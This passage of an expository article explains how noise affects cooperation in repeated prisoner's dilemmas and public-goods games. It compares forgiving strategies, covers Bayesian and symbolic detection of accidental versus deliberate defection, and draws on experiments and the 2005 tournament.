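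In the noisy version, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. A failure to contribute always appeared correctly, and the errors did not change anyone's payoff. Some groups could not punish. In others, participants saw the records and could then assign up to five deduction points to each fellow member, giving up one of their own points for each deduction point. Under regular punishment, each deduction point took 3 points from its target, and no one could lose more than they had just earned in the contribution game. Under strong punishment, each deduction point took 6, with no such limit.

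| Punishment available | Contribution, no noise | Contribution, noise | Net earnings, no noise | Net earnings, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Earnings are given as average points per participant per round. They rose with the severity of punishment when there was no noise, but with noise they first fell and then rose. Regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but participants earned less than the 20 points they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions raised their earnings to about 24.8 points, and punishing and being punished then took away 5.7.

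The evidence for the drop is mixed. Under noise, group averages did not differ significantly between regular punishment and no punishment (p = 0.319), but Ambrus and Greiner found a significant loss of about 2.9 points in a regression. Strong punishment did significantly better than regular punishment, but its advantage over no punishment was not significant.

Deterrence can explain this pattern. Keeping the points gained a participant 10 and raised the chance of a bad record from 10% to 100%. To cancel that gain, a bad record had to bring about 11 points more in deductions than a good one. In the noisy groups, the average difference was about 5.5 points under regular punishment and 8.4 under strong punishment. Regular punishment was therefore frequent and expensive but deterred little. Strong punishment came closer to cancelling the gain, and because more people contributed, participants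 assigned fewer than half as many deduction points.

Punishment also discouraged people who received it by mistake. Contributors who received deductions were less likely to contribute in the next round, and the effect grew with the number of deduction points. The effect was weaker among those whose public record was wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

Changing who decides on punishment can help. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) let group members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than individual punishment, with and without noise, mainly because it curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. Giving the power to a single punisher was less successful, as the title of Fischer and colleagues' 2016 paper indicates: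 *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation*.

### When is a misfire a failure?

A misfire is still a failure, even when agents are better off keeping the punishment than giving it up. The firms in Green and Porter's model would choose the same arrangement again after any number of undeserved price wars, because without the wars they would lose the cartel. Likewise, two agents with a 10% false-alarm rate can accept an average of 2.75 if the alternative is 1.

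This defence works for misfires that deterrence requires, and the payoff formula shows how much misfiring that is. In the reference game, the agents can see each other's moves, so they can treat any defection as the bad signal. A defection appears in about 2% of rounds when both try to cooperate and in about 99% when one tries to defect. In the best symmetric arrangement, both agents defect for about one round after any defection and then return to cooperation. This earns about 2.95 a round, including the effect of flipped moves on payoffs. Two agents that always try to cooperate earn 2.99, so deterrence lowers the payoff by only 0.04 points a round.

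Two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25 points a round in the long run under the same noise, 0.74 less than unconditional cooperators. Necessary punishment accounts for only about a twentieth of this loss. The rest comes from agents answering punishment with punishment, which adds no deterrence beyond what the better arrangement provides. Grim trigger is even harder to defend, because it permanently ends cooperation after an accident that about one round of joint defection could have resolved.

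Punishment can also fail without a feud, if it lowers payoffs by more than the cooperation it secures raises them. This plausibly happened in the groups with regular punishment in Ambrus and Greiner's noisy treatment. Milder sanctions might not have helped those groups, because the existing ones were already too weak to remove the temptation to keep the points. The groups needed a stronger deterrent, better evidence or no punishment at all.

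The defence also assumes that there is a temptation to deter. If two agents share the same goal, so that neither gains by defecting, T is no greater than R and they would cooperate without any threat. Punishment between them then only makes them worse off. A misfire can also affect other people differently from the two agents. For example, a price war hurts a cartel's members but benefits its customers.

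## Which ways of forgiving restore cooperation, and what does each cost?

A feud ends when an agent leaves a defection unanswered. The agent that suffered the defection can overlook it, or the agent that committed it can accept its punishment without hitting back. Two agents can also treat a round of joint defection as a signal to resume cooperating. All three methods can recover most of what tit-for-tat loses to noise. They differ in how much they give away to a partner that defects on purpose, and some work only if both agents saw the same moves.

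### Overlooking some defections

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgives a defection with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is one third, and noise flips A's move to defection in round 10 of the reference game. One time in three, B forgives the defection and both agents cooperate in round 11. Otherwise B punishes A in round 11, and A has the same one-in-three chance of forgiving B in round 12. They keep alternating punishments until one of them forgives.

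Each agent punishes two thirds of defections, so m is 2/3, and an accident leads to 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 defections on average, including the accident itself. A lone defection lowers the pair's combined payoff from 6 points to 5, so each agent loses about 1.5 points per accident. With about two accidents every hundred rounds, the average payoff is about 2.97, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat. Feuds end by chance, so some last much longer than others, and about one accident in eight leads to five or more punishments.

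A designer can't raise the forgiveness rate freely, because at some point partners do better by defecting on purpose. The usual formula for the largest safe rate, g, goes back to Molander's 1985 paper on generosity and assumes patient agents:

g = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The term 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) covers a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation. The partner gains T − R = 2 points by defecting, but with probability 1 − g the generous agent punishes it and it loses R − S = 3 points. Defecting once brings no net gain on average if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The other term covers a partner that defects in every round. This partner gets 5 points when the generous agent forgives it and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g, which beats steady cooperation only if g is above 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so the largest safe rate in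 the reference game is 1/3.

| Chance of overlooking a defection | Retaliation ratio m | Average payoff with its own kind | Payoff of a constant defector (without flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.00 |

Grim (1996) uses "generous tit-for-tat" both for rules that forgive a tenth of defections and for rules that forgive a third. Forgiving a tenth already provides most of the benefit. Going from 10% to 33% adds only 0.06 points a round among cooperators, but gives a constant defector almost a full point more. Staying below the limit of one third also leaves a margin against exploitation, because at exactly one third a single deliberate defection gains as much as it loses. The limit drops to about 26% if the partner discounts the future with a δ of 0.9.

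A forgiveness rate within the limit removes a self-interested partner's reason to defect, but it does not protect the agent from a partner that defects anyway, because of a fault or out of malice. At a rate of one third, such a partner earns 2.33 points a round and the generous agent earns 0.67, whereas both would earn 1 if the agent played tit-for-tat.

Making generous tit-for-tat a little more generous is enough to remove deterrence. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes "equalizer" strategies, which give every partner the same long-run payoff however that partner plays. One of them matches generous tit-for-tat in the reference game except after mutual defection, when it cooperates two thirds of the time instead of one third. Without flips, a partner that always defects averages 3 against it, the same as one that always cooperates.

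Generous tit-for-tat also does very poorly in a population of defectors, so it needs another strategy to displace them first, as Boerlijst and colleagues explain. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolution under noise among strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Constant defectors spread at first. A small group of agents close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat took over once the defectors had gone.

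### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats forgives by a fixed rule instead of at random, defecting only after its opponent defects twice in a row. When A defects by mistake in round 10, B keeps cooperating and no feud begins. B punishes only if A's moves flip in two successive rounds, a 1 in 10,000 chance, and A then keeps cooperating because B has defected only once. Two such agents average 2.99 in the reference game, the same as two unconditional cooperators.

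A constant defector gains little from the patience of tit-for-two-tats, which punishes it from the third round on. A partner that defects every other round gains much more, because it never defects twice in a row and so is never punished. It alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, measured this weakness in a noisy tournament with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1. Each attempt to cooperate had a 10% chance of coming out as a defection, and the partner had a 10% chance of misreading each cooperative move. An alternating strategy scored 4.28 against tit-for-two-tats, the highest score in any pairing. Tit-for-two-tats scored only 3.53 against itself, so an agent facing it did better by exploiting it than by adopting the same strategy.

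### Accepting the punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat makes the agent that started a feud responsible for ending it. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the strategy in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, and Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that it can be evolutionarily stable when agents make mistakes. Each agent is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. Cooperating puts an agent in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing, in which case the defection counts as punishment and the agent keeps its good standing. An agent using contrite tit-for-tat defects when that counts as punishment and cooperates otherwise.

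| Round | A's move | B's move | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | cooperate | cooperate | good | good | 3, 3 |
| 10 | defect (slip) | cooperate | bad | good | 5, 0 |
| 11 | cooperate | defect | good | good | 0, 5 |
| 12 | cooperate | cooperate | good | good | 3, 3 |

Through round 11, play is the same as under tit-for-tat. In round 12, A cooperates instead of retaliating, because B's defection was a legitimate punishment for A's accidental one. Each agent gets 5 points over rounds 10 and 11 instead of 6, so with two such accidents every hundred rounds, the average payoff is about 2.98 per round.

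Contrition works without either agent acting against its own interest. B gets 5 by punishing a contrite partner and would get only 3 by letting the slip pass. A could defect in round 11 to avoid the sucker's payoff, but it would gain only one point and face the same punishment a round later. A constant defector stays in bad standing and gets 1 a round, as it would against tit-for-tat. Contrition therefore loses slightly fewer points than generosity when moves slip, without giving defectors anything extra.

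The strategy needs more than a record of recent moves. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that in a long run of alternating defections, only the agent that began it is in bad standing. If the first defection is too old to appear in the record, an agent cannot tell who began the run, so it has to store the standings and update them each round. A running count of defections can serve a similar purpose. Axelrod discusses a rule by Bernd Lahno, "Moderate Envy", which defects whenever the other player has defected more often than it has. After A defects by mistake, B has one fewer defection, so it defects once and their counts are equal again.

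Misreadings defeat contrition. Suppose that no moves flip, but B misreads A's cooperation in round 10 as a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | B's standing, according to A | A's standing, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cooperate | cooperate (misreads A) | good | bad |
| 11 | cooperate | defect | bad | good |
| 12 | defect | cooperate | good | bad |
| 13 | cooperate | defect | bad | good |

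B defects in round 11 because it believes A is in bad standing. A knows it cooperated, so it treats B's move as an unprovoked defection and punishes it in round 12. B has just seen A cooperate, considers the matter settled, and treats A's punishment as a new offence. Each agent believes throughout that its own standing is good, so neither has a reason to be contrite.

Contrition doesn't help at all if misreadings are the only errors. A contrite agent then defects only when it believes it has good reason, so it always considers itself in good standing. Its rule reduces to defecting whenever it sees a defection, which is tit-for-tat, and the long-run average payoff is again 2.25. The same thing happens if moves flip without the agents' knowledge, as in the noisy tournament that Au and Nau entered, because an agent that doesn't know it has defected can't recognize that it deserves punishment.

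With the mixture of errors in Herrera and Kydd's tournament, two contrite agents averaged a payoff of 2.17, compared with 2 for steady mutual defection and 5 for mutual cooperation. Herrera and Kydd also describe disagreements that a better record would not settle. In 1914, the Allies thought Germany had started the war by invading Belgium, while Germany regarded Russia's mobilisation as the decisive act. Both sides knew the sequence of events but disagreed about which event counted as a defection.

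### Starting again after joint defection

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves, regardless of which one defected.

Suppose A's move accidentally flips to defection in round 10, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. In round 11, A repeats its successful defection and B switches from cooperation to defection, so both get 1. After this low payoff, both switch, and they are cooperating again in round 12. On average, each agent loses half a point in round 10 and another two points in round 11. Over many rounds, the agents average about 2.95 points each per round.

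The joint defection in round 11 makes this strategy lose more payoff than generosity or contrition, but it also makes the strategy robust to misreading. If B misreads A's cooperation in round 10, B defects alone in round 11, both defect in round 12, and both cooperate in round 13. The agents don't need to agree on who defected first, because both see the joint defection and respond by cooperating. As with tit-for-tat, misreadings and slips at the same rate give the same average payoff, here 2.95.

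A constant defector can exploit win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps returning to cooperation. It cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, then switches back. It averages 0.5 per round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. In the reference game, a constant defector therefore earns slightly more from a win-stay, lose-shift partner than another win-stay, lose-shift agent would.

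Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for the strategy to be evolutionarily stable, which means that rivals cannot invade a population that uses it:

T + δP < R + δR.

An agent that defects against a win-stay, lose-shift partner gets T now and P in the next round, where cooperation would have brought R twice. With the reference payoffs, cooperating is better only if 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which requires a δ above 1 and so can never hold. If T were even slightly smaller, the condition would hold for δ close enough to 1. With T at 3.5, any δ above 1/4 would be enough.

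Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits tolerant partners. If noise flips its move to defection against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting until another flip stops it.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of joint defection. It is stable if R + δR + δ²R > T + δP + δ²P, which holds in the reference game when δ is above about 0.62. The second round of punishment lowers its average payoff against itself from 2.95 to about 2.91, but a constant defector can exploit it in only one round out of three and averages 2.33 instead of 3.

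### Punishing for a fixed time

A designer might prefer a simpler rule, where any defection starts a punishment of fixed length and then cooperation resumes. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) call this limited retaliation in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*. They study a different setting, in which agents can revise their moves at random times before a deadline and only the final moves count. If either agent departs from a cooperative plan, both defect for a set fraction of the time remaining, then return to the plan whatever happened in the meantime. In their experiments, this strategy was more robust than grim trigger.

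A slip does not start a spiral, because defections during the punishment do not count as new offences. In the reference game, two rounds of joint defection deter a deliberate defector if δ is above about 0.62, the same condition as for Prudent Pavlov, and also give an average of about 2.91 points a round. Every further round of punishment lowers each agent's average by roughly another 0.04 points.

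The fixed length becomes a problem when agents misread moves. If B alone believes that A defected in round 10, B defects in rounds 11 and 12. A sees the defection in round 11 and defects in rounds 12 and 13. B has finished punishing by round 13, so it treats A's defection in that round as a new offence and defects for two more rounds. The punishment periods stay out of step, and the agents average 2 points a round until another misreading brings the periods back into step. If each agent misreads 1% of moves, their long-run average is about 2.14, which is worse than tit-for-tat. Prudent Pavlov punishes for just as long but avoids this problem because it waits for two joint defections instead of counting its own.

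### When the partner forgives differently

All of these averages are for two agents with the same rule. A contrite agent does worse against plain tit-for-tat, because contrition repairs only the contrite agent's own errors. If the contrite agent defects by mistake, it accepts one punishment and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat agent defects by mistake, the contrite agent punishes it, tit-for-tat retaliates, and the contrite agent treats this as a new offence. The pair averages about 2.6 points a round in the long run. A generous agent repairs its partner's errors as well as its own, and averages about 2.9 with a tit-for-tat partner.

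Wu and Axelrod added noise to the field of Axelrod's second tournament, whose entrants had written their rules for a world without errors. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat did even better when they had. Because players that have not adapted don't repair their own mistakes, the other side has to forgive them. As the population evolves and more players repair their own mistakes, overlooking defections becomes less necessary but still leaves a player open to exploitation. According to Herrera and Kydd, contrition had the advantage at noise levels above 1%. Neither win-stay, lose-shift nor a generous version of it did well in that field.

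Two forgiving rules can fail to sustain cooperation with each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated what happens when contrite tit-for-tat plays win-stay, lose-shift and the agents occasionally make moves they didn't intend. With the reference payoffs, each agent averages about 2.33, although either would earn close to 3 against a copy of itself. After such an error, they fall into a three-round cycle. Both defect, then win-stay, lose-shift cooperates while the contrite agent is still punishing it, and then the contrite agent cooperates just as win-stay, lose-shift switches back to defection. Agents from different designers could easily end up in such a pairing, and testing each against copies of itself would not reveal the problem.

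The evolutionary simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues favour contrition when slips are the only errors. They started 100 populations with constant defectors and let new strategies arise by mutation. Each move had a 0.1% chance of slipping. With a temptation payoff of 3.5, 71 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it, and 20 with win-stay, lose-shift or its relatives. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or its relatives, and none with win-stay, lose-shift. But they conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once agents misread each other.

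Generous rules did well in the noisy tournament by Bendor and colleagues, where players chose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale. This was a harder case because players could not see each other's actual choices, so the two sides often had different ideas of what had happened.

Herrera and Kydd's strategy for the same problem, Don't Look Back in Anger, retaliates when its partner exploits it, with two exceptions. It cooperates after two rounds of joint defection, and also when it is exploited in the round right after it exploited its partner. With the second exception, the strategy can detect the alternating pattern of an echo from its own payoffs and stop it, without needing to identify which player started it. In the reference game, a slip or a misreading leads to only two defections in total.

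In their evolutionary tournament, Herrera and Kydd varied the rate of each type of error from 0 to 15%, and this strategy won in most combinations. Tit-for-two-tats won where slips were rare. The comparison is less damaging to generosity than it looks, because their generous strategy forgave just 5% of defections, while the formula for the largest safe rate gives 75% with their payoffs. Those payoffs also protect the most frequent winner from a partner that defects every other round. Without noise, such a partner would average 4.5 against it, less than the 5 it could get by cooperating. With the reference payoffs, the partner would average 3.25, more than it would get by cooperating.

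### How people forgive

People seem to prefer patience to the other remedies. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being randomly flipped. Participants learned when their own move had been flipped, but not when their partner's had.

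When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, 42% of participants who had cooperated so far went on cooperating after their partner's first defection in games without noise. The figure was 77% when one move in sixteen was an error and 66% at the higher error rate, so leniency did not rise steadily with noise. Participants were also more willing to resume cooperation after punishing when there was noise. They did so in 19% of cases without noise, 47% at the lower error rate and 32% at the higher one. Many explained afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error.

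Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies best explained participants' choices. When cooperation was most profitable and the error rate was the higher of the two tested, about 20% of participants played tit-for-two-tats, and many others used similar strategies, retaliating only after two or three defections. Only about 7% played tit-for-tat. Most of the leniency came from looking back over several rounds rather than from forgiving single defections at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even in the treatment where it was an equilibrium.

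Leniency was profitable there too. Against the estimated mix of partners, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 25.4 for win-stay, lose-shift and 21.0 for constant defection. Yet about 23% of participants always defected. Someone who never cooperates has little chance to find out that cooperation would have earned more. When cooperation gave the partner only one and a half times what it cost the cooperator, constant defection was both the most common strategy and the most profitable.

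Tit-for-two-tats succeeded partly because hardly any participants exploited it by alternating between cooperation and defection. That strategy could have invaded a population of tit-for-two-tats players in every treatment. Software agents can't count on the same leniency, because they may face partners that have searched systematically for such weaknesses.

A player can also be generous by giving back slightly more than they received. Van Lange and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players repeatedly chose how many of their ten coins to give away. Each coin was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. Participants believed their partner was human, but it was a program that returned either exactly as many coins as the participant had last given or one more. In the noisy conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds.

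| Partner's rule | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in participant's gifts | Noise in partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the same number | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Returns one more | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

The figures are the average number of coins participants meant to give. With the generous partner, noise no longer had a significant effect on giving. If both players match each other exactly, two lost coins stay lost, and the next incident removes two more. A partner that adds a coin each time gradually makes up the loss.

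Without noise, the extra coin did not help. Participants gave slightly less to the generous partner, although the difference was not significant. Noise also made the program that returned exactly what it received seem meaner, although its strategy did not cause the errors. When noise affected both players' gifts, participants rated this exactly matching partner 3.76 on a scale of kindness and generosity and the generous partner 5.57. Without noise, the ratings were 5.04 and 5.74.

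### Choosing between the remedies

Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between cooperating readily and being hard to exploit. Contrition avoids this trade-off only when monitoring is good, because both agents must see the moves actually made. It is therefore the best choice for agents that share a reliable log. Without one, an agent has to accept some exploitation, and the best way to forgive depends on which kind of exploitation it is more likely to face.

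The table below gives long-run average earnings under the reference payoffs. The two noise columns show what an agent earns with a partner of its own kind when 1% of moves are made by mistake, or when each agent misreads 1% of its partner's moves and cannot check them against its payoff. The last two columns show what an exploiting partner earns without noise. A value above 3 means the partner earns more by exploiting than by cooperating.

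| Strategy | Slips | Misreadings | Partner that always defects | Partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Fixed two-round punishment | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
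| Don't Look Back in Anger | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.33 | 3.25 |

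## How can an agent tell an accident from a real defection?

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of all defections, whatever caused them. An agent that could estimate the cause could forgive accidents and punish only cheats. It can't see its partner's intentions, but it can compare how often an honest partner and a cheat would produce the moves it has observed.

Suppose that 90% of possible partners are honest and defect only by accident, in 5% of rounds, while the other 10% are cheats who defect in 30% of rounds. Out of 1,000 new partners, 45 honest ones and 30 cheats defect in the first round. A partner that defects in that round therefore has a 30/75 = 40% chance of being a cheat, so it is still more likely to be honest. A second defection in a row raises the chance to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%.

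This calculation follows Bayes' rule, which revises a belief according to how well each explanation predicts the evidence. A cheat is six times as likely to defect as an honest partner, so each defection multiplies the odds of a cheat by six. Two defections raise the odds from 1:9 to 6:9 and then to 36:9. Cooperative moves lower the odds, but it takes about six to cancel one defection. After 20 cooperative rounds and one defection, the chance that the partner is a cheat is only about 0.15%.

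To calculate the chance that a defecting partner is a cheat, an agent needs to know how often honest partners defect by accident and what share of partners are cheats. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, which they often aren't among software agents. If a fault that causes one defection has a 50% chance of causing another in the next round, a second defection *lowers* the chance that the partner is a cheat from 40% to 29%, because honest partners with a fault defect again more often than cheats do.

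### When the evidence is strong enough to punish

An agent that punishes can make a false positive, which is punishing a cooperator, and one that holds back can make a false negative, which is failing to punish a defector. Let a false positive cost A points and a false negative B points, and let p be the chance that the partner is a cheat. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and holding back has an expected cost of pB, so the agent should punish when

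p > A/(A + B).

Suppose an agent loses 10 points by letting a cheat off, roughly what this cheat takes from a cooperator in eleven rounds of the reference game. The loss from a misfire depends on how the partner reacts. With slips in 5% of moves, two tit-for-tat agents in a feud each lose about 30 points before cooperation returns. An agent would lose about 100 points by misfiring against a grim-trigger partner with 50 rounds left to play, and perhaps 5 against a forgiving partner.

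| Partner, if honest | Cost of a misfire | Punish when the chance of a cheat exceeds | Defections in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgives quickly | 5 | 33% | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 75% | 2 |
| Plays grim trigger | 100 | 91% | 3 |

An agent can therefore be right to punish one partner and excuse another for the same defection. Waiting for repeated defections before punishing protects honest partners, but it also delays the punishment of cheats. An agent that punishes every defection goes 20 rounds on average before it first punishes an honest partner, and about 3 before it punishes a cheat. If it waits for two defections in a row, these averages rise to 420 and 14 rounds, and if it waits for three, to about 8,400 and 51.

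### Symbolic noise detection

A partner may also change its behaviour during the game, which makes a long record of cooperation misleading. Au and Nau designed their tournament program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), to distinguish such changes from accidents, using a method they called symbolic noise detection.

DBS first builds a model of its partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Each rule gives the partner's chance of cooperating next. Initially, DBS assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat. When the partner has responded to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a firm rule. Where it has no firm rule, it estimates a probability from past moves, giving more weight to recent ones.

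If the partner then breaks a firm rule, DBS counts the violation but keeps acting as though the rule still held. The count returns to zero as soon as the partner follows the rule again. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner accidentally defects after a long run of mutual cooperation. DBS treats the defection as an accident and cooperates in the next round, so the partner has nothing to retaliate against and no feud begins. Within two rounds, the partner has again answered mutual cooperation with cooperation, which resets the count.

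DBS treats the partner as changed only when the violations persist. In the most successful version, the violation count had to exceed 4. The program then learns new rules, while using the old ones until the partner's moves contradict them.

DBS uses this model to plan its moves. Au and Nau explain in their longer account that it looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the move with the highest expected total payoff, assuming the partner follows the rules in the model. Against a partner that appears to play tit-for-tat, that move is always to cooperate.

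The method also helps when noise flips one of the program's own moves without its knowledge. The partner's retaliation then looks like an unprovoked defection, but DBS treats it as a probable accident and does not retaliate.

A simpler program might average the partner's moves to reduce the effect of accidents, but a cluster of accidents can distort an average that favours recent moves. With 10% noise, a player has an 84% chance of slipping in two successive rounds at some point in a 200-round game. Au and Nau also entered a program that relied on such averages, with a forgiveness rule but no noise detection. It came around 30th in three runs of the competition and around 70th in the other two.

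### The 2005 competition

The noisy category of the 2005 competition had 165 entries, a noise level of 10% and games of 200 rounds. The best version of DBS came third, with an average of 408.0 points a game, and seven of its nine versions finished in the top ten. The two programs above it, BWIN with 433.8 points and IMM01 with 414.1, each had 19 other programs supporting it.

Participants could enter up to 20 programs, and three of them used all 20 places for a team. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how members of such a team recognise each other by a pre-arranged series of opening moves. After that, the "slave" programs cooperated while their "master" defected, so the master earned 5 points a round except in rounds affected by noise. The slaves defected against everyone else to keep rivals'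 scores low.

The teams also lowered the overall rate of cooperation. Among the 105 programs outside the teams, 31% of rounds ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 13% across the whole field. BWIN and its slaves averaged 379.9 points, and IMM01 and its slaves averaged 351.7, both well below DBS. According to Au and Nau's analysis, DBS would have won if the rules had limited teams to ten programs. Au had also entered 20 programs, made up of nine versions of DBS, ten forgiving variants of tit-for-tat and the averaging program. They did not collude, but they probably gave DBS more cooperative partners than it would otherwise have met.

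A comparison with tit-for-two-tats is better evidence for the method. Against the 105 programs outside the teams, DBS and tit-for-two-tats each achieved mutual cooperation in about 55% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. But tit-for-two-tats cooperated while its partner defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for DBS. Tit-for-two-tats finished 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd. DBS has also done well against newer opponents. In a tournament with 5% noise in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), it won 75% of the runs and never ranked below second.

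The competition also showed how easily people misjudge intent, even when they can see every move. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich examined a 2005 category that allowed only one program per entrant, where their own program had narrowly lost. Two low-scoring programs seemed to be feeding points to the winner, but Slany and Kienreich decided that their suspicion was most likely mistaken, because the two had also fed points to their own program, which they knew was not colluding. Both leading programs tried to repair accidental feuds, and those attempts had apparently triggered the behaviour.

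### Irregular partners, late reactions and hidden cheating

Symbolic noise detection works best with partners that behave consistently. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger always respond to the same history in the same way, so a departure is easy to notice. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, so no firm rule describes its responses, and a partner has more trouble telling its accidents from its intended moves. If DBS needed three identical responses to form a rule, a partner that punishes two thirds of defections would have about a 30% chance of punishing the first three, which would lead DBS to conclude wrongly that it always punishes.

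DBS is also slow to react to a real change, but it loses only one point for each extra round it cooperates with a constant defector, compared with two for each round of mutual defection with a cooperative partner.

A more serious weakness is that DBS can't distinguish occasional deliberate defections from accidents. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but sometimes defects without provocation. If the hypocrite behaves normally for a few rounds between defections, the violation count keeps returning to zero, however long the cheating continues.

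Au and Nau suggest in a footnote that statistical hypothesis testing would be a better way to collect evidence. An agent could test whether its partner defects more often than noise alone would explain. But this takes time. With 10% noise, a hypocrite that also chooses to defect in a tenth of rounds appears to defect 18% of the time. Telling 18% from 10% with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 200 rounds, the full length of a game in the competition. By then, the hypocrite has gained about 30 points against a partner that never retaliates.

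Less noise doesn't reduce that total. With 1% noise, the hypocrite has to defect less often. If it deliberately defects in 1% of rounds, it gains far less per round, but the test takes about 1,600 rounds, so its total gain is again about 30 points.

Generous tit-for-tat punishes deliberate and accidental defections alike, so it deters cheating disguised as an accident without having to detect it. A rule that excuses defections because they look accidental loses this protection. Communication may not restore it. Au and Nau believe that no protocol can reliably identify the accidents unless the agents fully trust each other.

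### Inferring what the partner wants

Recent work has returned to Bayes' rule with richer models of the partner. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers its partner's motives. It weights its partner's payoff by its belief that the partner values others in the same way, then adds the result to its own payoff. The belief starts at 50%, and the agent updates it with each move, allowing for a known rate of accidents.

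The agent also considers what its partner had reason to believe. If Alice withholds help from Bob without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. But if he had just withheld help from her, he recognises that she may only be reciprocating. Tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between these two cases.

In evolutionary simulations with nine-round relationships, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. It was much more sensitive to misreadings than to action errors. When agents met only once but could watch each other's dealings with others, cooperation survived even when over 20% of actions were errors, but selfish agents took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. Each agent assumes that the others saw what it saw, so a misreading leaves them with conflicting beliefs that neither knows about. Contrite tit-for-tat fails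 under misreading for much the same reason.

Understanding a partner better is not enough to make an agent cooperate reliably. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found that learning about the partner raised cooperation only slightly, and that agents still cooperated unreliably when they gave little weight to the partner's welfare.

It is harder for an agent to infer its partner's strategy when the partner is also inferring the agent's. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study an agent that estimates its partner's rule after every round and then plays that rule itself. The estimate can settle on the correct rule if the partner's rule is fixed, but it never settles when the partner is the same kind of agent, because each agent's strategy keeps changing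 in response to the other's.

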